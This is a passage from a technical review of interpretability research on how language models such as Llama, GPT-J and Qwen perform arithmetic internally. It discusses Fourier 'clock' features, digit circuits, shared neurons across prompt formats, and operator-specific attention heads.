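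GPT-J could still answer 80% of the prompts when only 4,587 of its neurons, about 1%, were kept and the others were replaced with their averages. The inputs to these neurons rose and fell in waves as a, b and a + b changed, mostly with the periods in the formula. Replacing the real inputs with fitted waves preserved roughly 75% of the performance. The neurons seem to work in two stages. In layers 14 to 18, they mainly read the helices for a and b and build the helix for a + b. In layers 19 to 27, they mainly read the helix for a + b and promote the answer.

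The missing piece is how the neurons combine the angles. A standard identity suggests one way:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

This requires multiplying a quantity from one operand by a quantity from the other. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that models use such identities, but they couldn't isolate the calculation. Their evidence is also weaker for Llama3.1-8B, where the helix for a + b explained less of the model's behaviour. They think Llama's gated neurons, which multiply two readings of the residual stream, may allow other methods.

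### Separate circuits for each digit

Baeumel and colleagues instead propose that different neurons handle different digits of the answer. In 347 + 231, one circuit would compute 7 + 1, another 4 + 3 and a third 3 + 2, all in the same pass. This would be surprising in Llama 3, since the model receives 347 as a single token rather than as separate digits.

They tested the idea by patching one digit's neurons at a time. With 347 + 231 = 578 as the original sum and 261 + 512 = 773 as the source, patching the units neurons should change 578 to 573. In Llama 3 8B, 200 pairs of additions in which the second operand varied gave these results:

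| Neurons patched | Probability lost by the original answer | Probability gained by the intended answer | Prompts where the model switched to the intended answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 78.9 points | 30.9 points | 51% |
| Tens | 57.3 points | 22.8 points | 33% |
| Hundreds | 77.0 points | 45.6 points | 68.5% |

The intended answer gained more than any other combination of digits from the two sums, which supports the idea that the neurons specialise, but the separation is far from complete. Patching the units neurons also added 10.6 points to the answer with both the units and tens digits from the source. In each experiment, about 25 to 30 points went to answers that didn't combine digits from the two results, so the patch often disrupted the calculation instead of changing one digit.

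The experiments also worked in Llama 3 70B, but the model switched to the intended answer on only 15% to 33.5% of additions. None of these sums involved carries, where one digit's result affects the next.

### Steering the answer

Ablation can show that a neuron matters without showing that it promotes a particular answer. In *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to make Llama3-8B give specific wrong answers, such as 137 instead of 136 for 120 + 16.

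They used activation patching to select 320 neurons across layers 16 to 31. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 92.0% to 0.3%, while removing 320 random neurons had no effect. They then trained a linear classifier to predict a digit of the result from the 320 activations, and used its weights to rank the neurons for each digit. To change a final 6 to a 7, they set the top 50 neurons for 6 to zero and the top 50 for 7 to their average activation on sums ending in 7.

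This produced the chosen units digit in 81.4% of cases and the chosen tens digit in 68.1%. For the hundreds digit, the rate was only 39.0%, even with 100 neurons per digit. The method also worked less well in other models. Its success rate for the units digit was below 50% in both Llama3.2-3B and Llama3-70B.

The results for individual digits give some support to the idea that the digits are arranged in a circle. Du and colleagues observed that steering often failed between digits that differ by 4 or 5, and suggested a connection with the helix. Changing a final 0 to a 9 worked 93.4% of the time and changing a 9 to a 0 worked 99.4% of the time, even though these digits would be the furthest apart on a line. On average, steering worked 96% of the time between neighbours on the circle, including 9 and 0, and 62% of the time between digits on opposite sides.

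Only 66 of the 320 neurons (21%) passed Nikankin and colleagues' matching test, compared with 91% in the original study. The two figures aren't directly comparable because Du and colleagues tested only for single digits of the result, not for ranges, remainders or operand patterns. Still, a neuron can evidently help determine a digit without activating most strongly on sums with that digit.

### Do these accounts conflict?

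*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides much of the earlier research into studies that find algorithms and studies that find heuristics. The division is less clear for a single neuron, because the same activations can fit both descriptions.

Suppose a neuron's activation follows a wave with period 10 that peaks when the sum ends in 4. If the peak is 1, the activation is 0.81 for sums ending in 3 or 5, 0.31 for sums ending in 2 or 6, and negative for the rest. Kantamneni and Tegmark would call this a Fourier feature. Nikankin and colleagues' program would compare the neuron's highest-scoring prompts with the prompts whose sums end in 4, find a near-perfect match, and label the neuron a heuristic for that pattern. Their test uses only the highest-scoring prompts, so it can't distinguish a smooth wave from a neuron that is active for sums ending in 4 and inactive for sums ending in 3 or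 5.

A good fit to waves isn't decisive either, because any pattern that depends only on the last digit can be written as a sum of waves with periods of 10, 5, 10/3, 5/2 and 2. The Fourier account is informative only if a few waves are enough to fit the pattern and changing them changes the model's answer.

Feucht and colleagues provide evidence of this kind for Llama-3.1-8B, the model for which Kantamneni and Tegmark's evidence was weakest. The 28 neurons in layer 18, which the model also uses to add hours and months, fall into groups according to the period with which their activations rise and fall. Each neuron's output vector writes to the circle with the same period. The researchers could also steer the model towards a chosen sum by changing only the circular features, but they had to make these ten times their usual size, which suggests that later layers also rely on other information.

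Baeumel and colleagues suggest that heuristic neurons may be parts of digit circuits. A neuron that responds to the units digit is sensitive to a period of 10, and one that responds to results from 900 to 999 is sensitive to the hundreds digit. The researchers examined the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each digit in each layer and found many such cases, including a neuron in the units circuit that detects even results. They describe this analysis as small and preliminary.

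Researchers still disagree about whether the neurons carry out the Clock algorithm or a bag of separate heuristics. The Clock algorithm is a single procedure that works for any two numbers, so its errors should come from imprecise angles. A bag of heuristics could have gaps, such as a neuron that usually responds to even operands but fails to respond to 226. Nobody has yet shown that Llama's neurons carry out the whole Clock calculation, or that the heuristics are independent rules with no common mechanism.

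### What each account predicts for 3 + 4 × 5

In 3 + 4 × 5, where the values to add are 3 and 20, a neuron that responds to the visible operands should misfire, while one that responds to whatever two values reach it could still work. The circle with period 10 shows the difference:

| What the neurons combine | Total angle | Last digit they promote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 20 | 108° + 0° = 108° | 3, as in the right answer, 23 |
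| 3 and 4 | 108° + 144° = 252° | 7 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 108° + 144° + 180° = 432°, or 72° | 2 |

Under the bag-of-heuristics account, whether a neuron's heuristic works in compositional arithmetic depends on the neuron. In 6 + 2 × 4, the 2 in the prompt fits the pattern of the layer-17 neuron that responds to remainders of 2, but the values to add, 6 and 8, do not. If the neuron responds to the 2, it contributes a pattern that belongs to a different sum. Other operand heuristics might do no harm. For example, a neuron that responds when both operands are below 100 would be right for 3 + 4 × 5 whether it responded to the 4 or the 20.

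Result heuristics look more promising, and they are more common. Naganna and colleagues classified the addition neurons in Llama-3-8B that are shared across symbolic, code and word-problem prompts. On symbolic prompts, nearly four in five labels concerned the result rather than the operands. But the operands of a two-number sum determine its result, so a neuron that combines the visible numbers can receive a "result" label, and it might not track the true result of a longer expression.

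The Clock account predicts successful reuse if the model has already computed 20 and placed it on the helix, because adding angles works equally well whether a number came from the prompt or from an earlier step. But the account doesn't explain how the model gets 20, because multiplying numbers isn't the same as adding their angles. The helix also fits multiplication less well. When Kantamneni and Tegmark tested GPT-J on multiplying by 1.5, the fitted helix raised the right answer's logit by 5.16, compared with 7.86 for the real vector.

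Digit circuits have a similar limit. Adding 3 and 20 is easy to split into digits, since the units are 3 + 0 and the tens are 0 + 2. Multiplying 4 by 5 is harder to split because the answer, 20, has a 2 in the tens place, while both inputs are single digits. If the circuits receive only the visible numbers, the tens circuit doesn't receive that 2. Baeumel and colleagues didn't test multiplication, so their account doesn't explain where it would come from.

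If the main addition step happens around layer 18, soon after the operands reach the "=" position, the model must also have computed the product by then. It could compute 4 × 5 earlier, at the position of the "5", and attention could then copy the 20 to the "=" position. Otherwise, the model would have to add in later layers, without the 28 neurons in layer 18.

In GPT-J, late neurons (layers 19 to 27) mainly turn a completed sum into an output token. They might do the same for 23, the answer to 3 + 4 × 5, even if the model used a completely different method to add. Finding that they contribute to this answer would show that the model reuses its method of writing numbers, which is a weaker result than reusing its method of addition.

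Some expressions can also hide an error. In 3 + 4 × 6 = 27, neurons that wrongly add 3 and 4 would still promote the correct last digit. A better test is 6 + 3 × 4 = 18, because none of the visible numbers ends in 8, and neither does the sum of any two of them, the sum of all three, the product 12, or the left-to-right answer, 36. Researchers could also adapt Stolfo and colleagues' same-result control by comparing 3 + 4 × 5 with 3 + 2 × 10. Both require adding 3 and 20, so a neuron that responds to the values being added should behave similarly in both, while a neuron that responds to the visible operands should behave differently.

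Stolfo and colleagues tested questions with three operands, such as "What is the difference between n₁ and the ratio between n₂ and n₃?" GPT-J answered fewer than 10% correctly, so they fine-tuned the smaller Pythia 2.8B, which reached about 40%. Fine-tuning raised the late MLPs' share of the total MLP effect from 13.5% to 24.7%, which suggests that the model learned to use the same region as for two-number questions. When the final result stayed the same, the share fell only to 13.6%, whereas on two-number questions it had fallen from 43.2% to 5.8%. The late layers may therefore carry intermediate results or operands as well as the final answer. Stolfo and colleagues patched whole layers, so the experiment can't show whether the model used the same neurons for three operands as for adding two numbers.

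## Do the same neurons work when the same sum is asked in another form?

The sum 6 + 8 can be written as "6 + 8 =", as a line of Python or as a story about apples. The question "what month is six months after August?" can be answered with the same sum, because August is month 8 and month 14 is February of the next year. Addition neurons that worked only on the layout "a + b =" would probably be little use in longer expressions, where the layout changes too. Changing the form of a sum is still an easier test than compositional arithmetic, because the model only has to add two numbers.

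### Six months after August

Feucht and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B about months, weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock. They paired every starting point with every offset up to twice the cycle's length, so the month questions ran from one to 24 months ahead. For offsets of up to one full cycle, the model answered 82% of month questions, 92% of weekday questions and 97% of hour questions correctly.

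The model could find these answers in two ways. At the position of the month's name, its vectors for the twelve months form a circle, with December next to January, so it could move six steps around the circle from August. Or it could treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February.

The model's mistakes suggest that it adds first and then converts the sum to a month. If it were moving around a circle of months instead, going past December should be no harder than staying within the year. But the model got every month question right when the sum was 12 or less, and only 55% right when it was larger.

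Experiments inside the model support this. When the researchers used distributed alignment search to swap the starting month or the offset at the last token position just before layer 18's MLP, the answer changed as expected in 93% and 98% of tests, respectively. Just after that MLP, swapping the starting month worked far less often, but they could now swap the answer itself, so the MLP seems to combine the two inputs. Yet probes couldn't reliably find a circle of answer months at that token position until layers 22 to 25, too late for the model to have used it for the addition.

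### Copying the sum into another question

If the model computes 14 for "six months after August", that 14 should be interchangeable with the one it computes for "6 + 8 =". To test this, the researchers took the part of the residual stream that holds the result in one task and copied it into the other.

They first copied results from addition prompts into questions about cycles. With the result of "6 + 8 =" inserted at layer 18, any month question should produce "February", the 14th month counting from January. On month questions, the expected answer appeared about as often as the model answers correctly without intervention. In each of the three cycles, it appeared at least 40% of the time.

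Copying in the other direction reveals the hidden sum. When the researchers inserted the result of "six months after August" into an unrelated addition prompt, the model tended to output 14 and never became more likely to output a month. In more than 60% of cases across the month questions, the model produced either the expected sum or that sum plus 100, such as 114. The researchers suggest the extra 100 appears because sums of months are always small, so the model never needs to represent the hundreds digit.

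The copied results also differ between sums that lead to the same month. Both 3 and 15 correspond to March, but results copied from questions with these sums made the model output different numbers. So at layer 18, the model hasn't yet reduced the full sum to a month.

This can show which step failed when the model answers wrongly. In "twenty months after October", for example, the sum is 30, which converts to June. On month questions that the model got wrong, copying the result into an addition prompt still revealed the correct sum in 63% of interventions, so in those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

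### What the 28 neurons do in each task

The activations of the 28 neurons rise and fall with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, which suit decimal numbers rather than the cycles of 7, 12 or 24 used for weekdays, months and hours. One neuron with a period of 10 responds similarly to "seven months after June" and "seven hours after 06:00", since both require adding 6 and 7. It also responds to "seventeen hours after 16:00", where the numbers end in 6 and 7. The addition neurons missing from the shorter lists for months and weekdays have longer periods, which matter less for small sums.

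Two of the neurons distinguish odd sums from even ones. When the researchers removed only these two on the months task, probability moved from the correct month towards the months on either side, whose numbers have the wrong parity.

The whole set matters in all four tasks, though by different amounts:

| Task | Full model | Only the 28 kept in layer 18 | The 28 removed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
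| Addition | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |
| Months, offsets 1 to 12 | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Weekdays, offsets 1 to 7 | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Hours, offsets 1 to 24 | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |

On hours, the model still answered about half the questions correctly without the 28 neurons, so other components must be able to do part of the computation. Reversing the sign of the neurons' activations lowered accuracy more than removing them did, to 16% on hours and 3% on addition. This makes sense if the activations vary between positive and negative as the sum changes, because reversing them would push the model towards wrong sums, not just remove information about the right one.

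The researchers also reworded the questions. On prompts like "Today is Friday. In three days, what day will it be?", the full model was 95% accurate. Keeping only the 28 neurons in layer 18 raised accuracy to 98%, and removing them lowered it to 50%. The results were less clear for a question about the time of a flight. The full model answered 39% correctly, compared with 20% with only the 28 neurons and 23% without them. Other neurons in the layer are evidently needed for that wording.

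It is also unclear which number the model gives each weekday. The researchers initially counted Monday as 1, but sums copied from weekday questions into addition prompts came out four too high, as if Monday were 5. When they steered the model's answers through its circular features, counting Saturday as 0 worked best, which would make Monday 2. The two numberings give Saturday and Sunday the same last digits but differ on the other five days. The researchers call this "messy" and don't claim to understand the numbering, though the ablations show that the neurons matter for weekday questions.

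The experiments didn't include questions about the distance between two months, or backward questions such as "what month is four months before July?", which require subtraction (7 − 4 = 3). The 28 neurons might help with subtraction too, since many important neurons serve more than one operator.

### Symbols, code and word problems

The form of a problem can greatly affect whether a model solves it. Naganna and colleagues gave three Llama models the same two-number problems as symbols, Python code and word problems. Llama-3-8B solved 75% of 2,520 multiplications when they were written as symbols, 97% as code and 65% as word problems. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, solved 21%, 73% and 48%. These gaps could exist because each form uses different neurons, or because the same neurons receive better information in some forms than in others.

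The researchers listed the top 200 neurons in each late layer separately for each form and operator, using 100 correctly answered prompts. For each operator, they then looked for neurons that appeared on the lists for all three forms. In Llama-3-8B, 784 addition neurons appeared on all three, about a quarter of the 3,200 on each list. Three random lists of that size would share fewer than one neuron on average. The overlap, as a share of all the neurons on the three lists, was greatest when the researchers kept only the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. The most important neurons are therefore more widely shared than lower-ranked ones, but most neurons on each full list are not common to all three forms.

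In the ablation tests, the shared neurons preserved nearly all the model's performance on addition and subtraction when the researchers replaced the activations of the other late-layer neurons with averages, provided the original lists were long enough (roughly 100 to 500 neurons per layer). Multiplication and division needed longer lists. Removing only the shared neurons quickly reduced performance in every form. In both tests, the researchers left the attention heads and earlier layers intact, so the results don't show that the model reads the three forms in the same way.

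### Repairing a failed answer

Naganna and colleagues then looked for problems that Llama-3-8B solved as code or as a word problem but got wrong as symbols. For each one, they copied the shared neurons' activations at the last token position from the successful run into the failed run. With lists of about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of the failed multiplications. For division, it corrected about 90% when the activations came from word problems, but the rate varied more when the activations came from code. Copying the activations of the same number of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost nothing.

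The researchers conclude that the failures come from different activations in a shared set of neurons, rather than from separate neurons for each form. The repair supports this, but it doesn't show that the neurons could have calculated the answer from the symbols. Suppose the model gets "226 + 68 =" wrong but solves the matching word problem. By the last token position in the successful run, the shared neurons are already promoting 294. Copying their activations into the failed run copies that answer too, so the later layers only have to output it.

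*A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) similarly distinguishes copying an activation state from transferring an operation. A stronger test would transfer whatever makes the model add, then check whether the model adds the numbers in the new prompt.

Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, ran this kind of test on whole layers rather than neurons. In word problems given to Llama-3 8B, information about the operator, such as the "+" implied by "buys", reached the last token position around layers 13 and 14. The operands followed in layers 15 and 16, and the calculation began at layer 18, mainly in the MLPs. When the researchers copied a layer's output from a problem that implied x − y into one that called for 5 + 3, the model applied the subtraction to the 5 and 3, and its answer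 changed from 8 to 2.

This order suggests that the failures on symbols might begin before the neurons that produce the answer. If those neurons are largely the same in every form, the problem may lie in the input they receive from earlier layers and attention heads. Naganna and colleagues left attention heads for future work, so they didn't test this explanation.

### Do the shared neurons keep the same job?

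Naganna and colleagues grouped Nikankin and colleagues' heuristic types into families such as "result range" and "operand pattern". They then classified each shared neuron separately for symbols, code and word problems to compare what it does in each form.

| Operator | Neurons with identical families in all three forms | Average overlap between two forms |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 53.9% | 0.83 |
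| Subtraction | 23.5% | 0.73 |
| Multiplication | 20.1% | 0.76 |
| Division | 24.8% | 0.67 |
| Average | 30.6% | 0.75 |

The average of 30.6% probably understates how consistent the neurons are, because an exact match requires every label to be the same. A neuron labelled "result pattern" and "result modulo" for symbols fails the test if it gains "result range" for code, even though it keeps the first two labels. The agreement was also far above chance, since only about 5% of addition neurons matched exactly when the researchers shuffled the labels.

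But the comparison is lenient in another way, because a family leaves out the details of the pattern. A neuron that responded to results from 240 to 270 in symbols and from 500 to 600 in code would count as "result range" in both. The method also gave no label to 190 of the 784 shared addition neurons. The shared neurons seem to do related jobs, but the labels can't show that each neuron makes the same contribution to the same sum when the form changes.

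For addition, exact agreement was 44.3% in Llama-3.2-3B and 36.0% in Llama-3.2-1B, both lower than in Llama-3-8B. All three are base models, which have not been further trained to act as assistants.

### Addition in ordinary text

Models also have to add when the prompt doesn't ask for a sum. Researchers found examples in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 Anthropic model, by training a second network to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs and studying that network's features. One feature responds when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, as in 36 + 59.

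The same feature was active in a table of astronomical measurements. One measurement began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicted that it would end at minute 45. The feature was also active in a citation to volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960. Adding 36 to 1959 gives 1995, the year volume 36 was published. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which shows that the feature influenced the answer.

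These are learned features, not neurons. A feature can combine the activity of many neurons, and the network that produces it only approximates the original model. The examples show that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a similar addition step in very different texts, but not that any individual neuron is reused. The researchers also couldn't fully explain what makes the model add in a given passage, or what determines which numbers it adds.

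### How separate is arithmetic from language?

Components that matter for arithmetic in every form might also matter for everything else the model does. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) compared arithmetic with language tasks in five models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The arithmetic prompts were three-number expressions, such as 2 × 1 + 3, written in digits or in words. The models also had to write out an expression in words without calculating it, choose a verb that agrees with its subject, and name the category a word belongs to.

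For each task, they selected the most important 2.5% of connections between attention heads, whole MLPs and other parts of the model. They call this set a circuit. They then tested each circuit on the other tasks by replacing the signals on all other connections with signals from a different prompt. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the model on the replacement prompt, and 1 means it does as well as the full model. Scores can exceed 1 if the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does.

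These are some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Circuit selected on | Score on digits | Score on number words | Score on verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating in digits | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Calculating in number words | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Writing out without calculating | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Verb agreement | 0.23 | 0.25 | 1.60 |
| Naming a word's category | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.56 |

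The two calculation circuits are nearly interchangeable, although one was found using digits and the other using words. This extends the evidence on how a sum is written to expressions with several operations, but only for connections between large components. The analysis treats each MLP as a single unit, so different neurons inside it could handle the two forms.

Kisako and colleagues conclude that arithmetic and language circuits are largely separate, though the separation is clearer in one direction than in the other. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for calculating in digits scored only 0.05 on naming a word's category, while the circuit for naming categories scored 0.79. But the category circuit scored 0.34 on digit calculations, more than half of what the calculation circuit scored. Some connections may be useful for many tasks, perhaps because they carry information to the last token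 position.

Models seem to use another circuit to recognise which operation comes first. When asked for the first term to calculate in 6 + 2 × 5, the model should answer 2 × 5. The circuit for this task scored only 0.29 on digit calculations in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.24 in Qwen3-8B. Kisako and colleagues tentatively suggest that models may compute several terms at once instead of first working out the order as people do.

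### Why the months task is only a small composition

To answer "six months after August", the model has to get 8 from "August" before it can add 6. The sum, 14, appears in neither the question nor the answer, but the model computes it as an intermediate result that researchers can copy out and later layers can convert to a month. The 28 neurons can therefore help to add a number that isn't written as a numeral, and their sum can be an input to another step instead of the final answer.

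The other two steps don't have to be arithmetic, however. Getting 8 from "August" only requires having memorised that August is the eighth month. The model could convert 14 to February by subtracting 12, but it could also have memorised which month goes with each number. Feucht and colleagues didn't analyse how the conversion works.

Two of their results fit memorisation better than a general calculation. Accuracy on month questions was 100% for sums up to 12, but fell to 68% in the next cycle and 31% in the one after. The model also did poorly when asked explicitly for the remainder after dividing a sum by 12, even though a general ability to find remainders would solve both tasks. Neither result rules out a calculation that works only for small sums of months.

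The months task therefore doesn't show that the result of one arithmetic operation can be used as input to another, as 3 + 4 × 5 and (3 + 4) × 5 both require. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for 4 + 5 appear to contribute to a later multiplication by 3, but this is a single example and concerns features rather than the neurons in Llama.

The months task would be a better test with a question such as "What month is two times three months after August?", which requires the model to calculate 6 before adding it to 8, for August. If researchers copied the result at layer 18 into an addition prompt, an output of 14 would suggest that the model had multiplied and then added. An output of 10 or 11 would suggest that it had added just the 2 or the 3 to 8. Removing the 28 neurons would then show whether the addition still depended on them.

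## Do the active units depend on which operators an expression contains?

If a model has some units for addition and others for multiplication, 3 + (4 × 5) should involve both, while (3 + 4) + 5 should need only the addition units. Researchers have tested this mainly on attention heads. The most detailed comparison of mixed expressions, published in 2025, found that the important heads change with the operators, but it didn't look at individual neurons. Like most work on this question, it measured how much each head mattered for the answer, not how active it was.

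### Heads that matter for a single operation

Two studies from 2024 compared the heads that matter for different operations, in models that are now long out of date. Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis*, studied Llama-7B, which has 32 layers with 32 heads each. They set each of the 1,024 heads to zero in turn and measured accuracy on 1,600 two-digit problems. Removing any one of 976 heads cost at most 2 points. Only three heads cost more than 10 points, and their effects depended strongly on the operation:

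| Head removed | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8% | 94.4% | 56.6% | 51.4% |
| Layer 17, head 22 | 42.9% | 72.3% | 50.5% | 48.2% |
| Layer 15, head 9 | 83.2% | 84.6% | 50.9% | 29.5% |
| Layer 14, head 19 | 92.5% | 93.2% | 51.3% | 13.8% |

Head 22 in layer 17 matters mostly for addition and subtraction, and head 19 in layer 14 matters almost only for division. Multiplication has no comparable head, since removing the head most important for it lowered accuracy by only about 7% to 11%, depending on the number of digits.

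Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, found that operations shared more components in Llama 2 7B. They replaced the output of one attention head at a time with that head's output on a prompt that had the same numbers but no calculation, such as "42 nothing 34 is equal to" instead of "42 plus 34 is equal to". Fewer than 5% of heads had much effect on the model's prediction of the right answer, and most of these were in layers 12 to 17. Almost the same heads were important for addition and subtraction, and some heads mattered for all four operations. More heads were important for multiplication and division than for addition and subtraction.

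The choice of comparison prompt may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Zhang and colleagues removed the operation instead of swapping one operator for another, which tends to pick out heads needed for any calculation. The studies also used different models and different measures of importance, so it is hard to say how much each choice contributed.

Zhang and colleagues also found that some important heads attend mainly to the numbers, while others attend to the operator. Head 2 in layer 14, for example, attends to "plus", "minus", "times" and "over", and to "power" in exponentiation. Such a head matters whichever operator is present, but the information it passes on presumably changes with the operator. So the list of important heads can stay the same across operators even though the heads carry information about the operator.

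They then compared the heads that matter for single operations with those that matter for GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems that mostly take several steps. Six of the top ten heads were the same. Removing these six lowered accuracy by 56% on single operations and 52% on GSM8K. Removing the four heads found only on GSM8K lowered accuracy by 2% on single operations and 26% on GSM8K. These four attend mainly to text, such as "GB" in a question about storage. The heads that matter for one operation therefore remain important when a problem has several operations, but the comparison didn't separate problems by operator.

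### Heads that fetch the numbers

More recent models show a similar pattern. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) searched for attention heads that matter for mathematics in six Llama and Qwen models. Testing every head separately takes over a thousand evaluations, so they removed heads in random groups. In Llama-3.1-8B, they measured accuracy on GSM8K 100 times, each time with about 20 heads removed. They then fitted a regression that estimates how much each head contributed to the drops in accuracy and sets most heads' contributions to zero. This works if few heads matter and their effects roughly add up.

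Removing the five heads with the largest estimated effects lowered scores by 40.6 points on GSM8K and 60.2 points on a benchmark of plain arithmetic, but by only 1.0 point on general language tests. When the heads were chosen on the arithmetic benchmark instead, the drops were similar, at 37.2 and 67.2 points. Two heads, in layers 15 and 16, accounted for most of the drop on GSM8K. Nikankin and colleagues had identified these two heads as copying the two operands to the end of the prompt.

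Every operator needs its operands, so these two heads probably matter as much for 3 × 4 as for 3 + 4. This is a guess, because Bair and colleagues didn't report results for each operator. They found that the chosen heads are far from sufficient, because a model with most of its other heads removed performed poorly.

Some other heads affect almost every task. Removing a single head in layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B lowered its scores by 81.3 points on mathematics, 63.4 on writing code and 37.9 on general language tests, and often made the model repeat itself. The researchers excluded such heads from their lists. Otherwise, a head could appear to serve every arithmetic operator only because the model can't produce sensible text without it.

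### Do both operators reach the end of the prompt?

To use units for two operators at the last token position, a model must bring information about both operators there. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, 2026) looked for this information in GPT-NeoX-20B, an older open model. After each attention and MLP step, they converted the residual stream at the last position into the token the model would predict if it stopped at that step. In 97.6% of two-number additions, the attention step in layer 37 made "+" a very likely prediction.

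They then tried prompts with three numbers, such as "75 + 16 − 48 =". The model answered at most 12% correctly for any combination of plus and minus signs. On prompts with one plus and one minus, the readings never showed both operators. In 62% of all three-number prompts, they showed at most one of the three operands. The researchers suggest that the model fails because too little of the input reaches the last position.

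Their other results make this less certain. On two-number sums, which the model usually answers correctly, the readings often showed only one operand, so information can be present without appearing as a token. Replacing layer 14's attention output with the output from a subtraction prompt also cut the probability of the right sum by more than 30%, so the model was evidently using information about the operator long before "+" became readable in layer 37.

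### Mixed expressions in Qwen2.5-14B

*Memory or Reasoning?* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied expressions with several operators. The researchers worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, and told it to give only the answer. Their main dataset covers all 32 ways to combine three numbers with two operators and a pair of brackets, with 2,000 examples of each. All operands, intermediate results and answers lie between 0 and 999. Every expression has brackets, so the dataset includes 3 + (4 × 5) but not 3 + 4 × 5, and the model never has to apply operator precedence.

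The researchers estimated the importance of the connections between attention heads and MLP layers, treating each MLP as one unit. For every expression, they made a second version with a different number or operator and compared the two using attribution patching with integrated gradients. Unlike most earlier studies, they scored connections separately at each token position, so they could see where in the expression a head was useful.

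The top 1% of connections recovered an average of 85% of the full model's performance. This is a strong result, but the selected set still contains tens of thousands of connections, because the model's 1,920 heads and 48 MLPs have millions of possible connections between them at each token position.

Two kinds of head stood out. *Early heads*, all before layer 28, move information between positions in the prompt, for instance from an operator to the number after it. *Late heads*, mainly in layers 23 to 37, move information to the last position, where the MLPs in layers 31 to 37 contribute most to the answer.

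### Comparing heads across ten operator groups

Li and colleagues sorted the expressions into ten groups according to their two operators: ++, +−, −−, +×, −×, ××, ÷×, +÷, −÷ and ÷÷. For each group, they listed the heads whose estimated effect exceeded a fixed threshold, and they compared every pair of lists by intersection over union:

overlap = heads on both lists / heads on at least one list

Suppose heads 1 to 4 matter for ++ and heads 3 to 6 matter for ××. Two heads are on both lists and six are on at least one, so the overlap is 2/6, or 0.33. If +× needs all six heads, its overlap with either of the other groups is 4/6, or 0.67. A model that combined its addition and multiplication heads this way would have higher overlaps between groups that share an operator.

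The real overlaps follow this pattern. Both early and late heads show three regions of high overlap, one for addition and subtraction, one for multiplication, and one for division. This is good evidence that the important heads depend on which operators an expression contains.

The overlap doesn't show that the model handles +× by combining the heads it uses for + and for ×. If +× used heads 1 to 4 and two new heads, 7 and 8, that matter for neither ++ nor ××, its overlap with ++ would still be 0.67. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to check whether the +× list contains heads missing from both other lists. Li and colleagues report overlaps between pairs of lists, which aren't enough to determine this.

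Overlap also has general weaknesses as a measure. If one group has five important heads and another has the same five plus 15 more, the overlap is only 0.25. A head just above the threshold counts as much as the most important head. And low overlap doesn't prove that two sets of heads have different functions, which is why Kisako and colleagues also tested each circuit on the other tasks. Li and colleagues don't report such a test between operator groups.

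The groups are also too broad to answer some questions about addition. Both 3 + (4 × 5) and (3 + 4) × 5 belong to +×, but addition is the last step in one and the first step in the other. If the model used different heads in these two cases, the overlap map would not show it. The researchers did compare expressions with brackets around the first pair of numbers and around the second pair, and found that the important MLPs were in much the same places, but they compared whole layers, not heads or neurons.

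### Two heads that follow the operators

Head 17 in layer 16 is an early head that links operators and operands in multiplication expressions. Its effect is largest in expressions that contain multiplication, followed by those that contain division. Li and colleagues think that heads like this help the model work out which numbers belong to which operator.

Head 17 in layer 32, a late head, attends from the last position back to the operands in additions and subtractions, so it seems to fetch the numbers that the later MLPs need. The researchers describe its effect as high in all expressions involving addition or subtraction, and as zero or negative in those involving multiplication or division. An expression such as 3 + (4 × 5) fits both descriptions. The summary therefore doesn't establish whether the head still fetches operands when addition appears alongside multiplication, which is the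 case that matters for compositional arithmetic.

Some important heads don't depend on the operators. Head 4 in layer 0 attends to words in the instruction, such as "specified", and has a large effect in all ten groups. Other early heads link brackets to operators or carry information about an operator to the number that follows it. The model therefore seems to use some heads for any expression and others for particular operators.

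### When the intermediate result appears

To find out whether the model computes intermediate results, Li and colleagues used Patchscopes, a method for reading information out of a model's vectors. For 3 + (6 − 2), the steps are:

1. Run the model on "3 + (6 − 2) =" and save the residual stream at one position and layer.
2. Run the model on "0 + (0 − 0) =" and insert the saved vector at the "=" position.
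3. Let the model finish, and record its answer.

An answer of 4 suggests that the vector carried the intermediate result, and an answer of 7 suggests that it carried the final one. The zeros keep the second prompt from contributing numbers of its own.

At the operands' positions, the numbers became gradually harder to read from around layer 15 and much harder after layer 30. From around layer 31, intermediate and final results began to appear at the last position. Li and colleagues conclude that the model first gathers information about the whole expression at the last position and then calculates there, rather than working through the expression one position at a time. But they took readings only at the operands and at "=", so they could have missed an intermediate result stored at a closing bracket.

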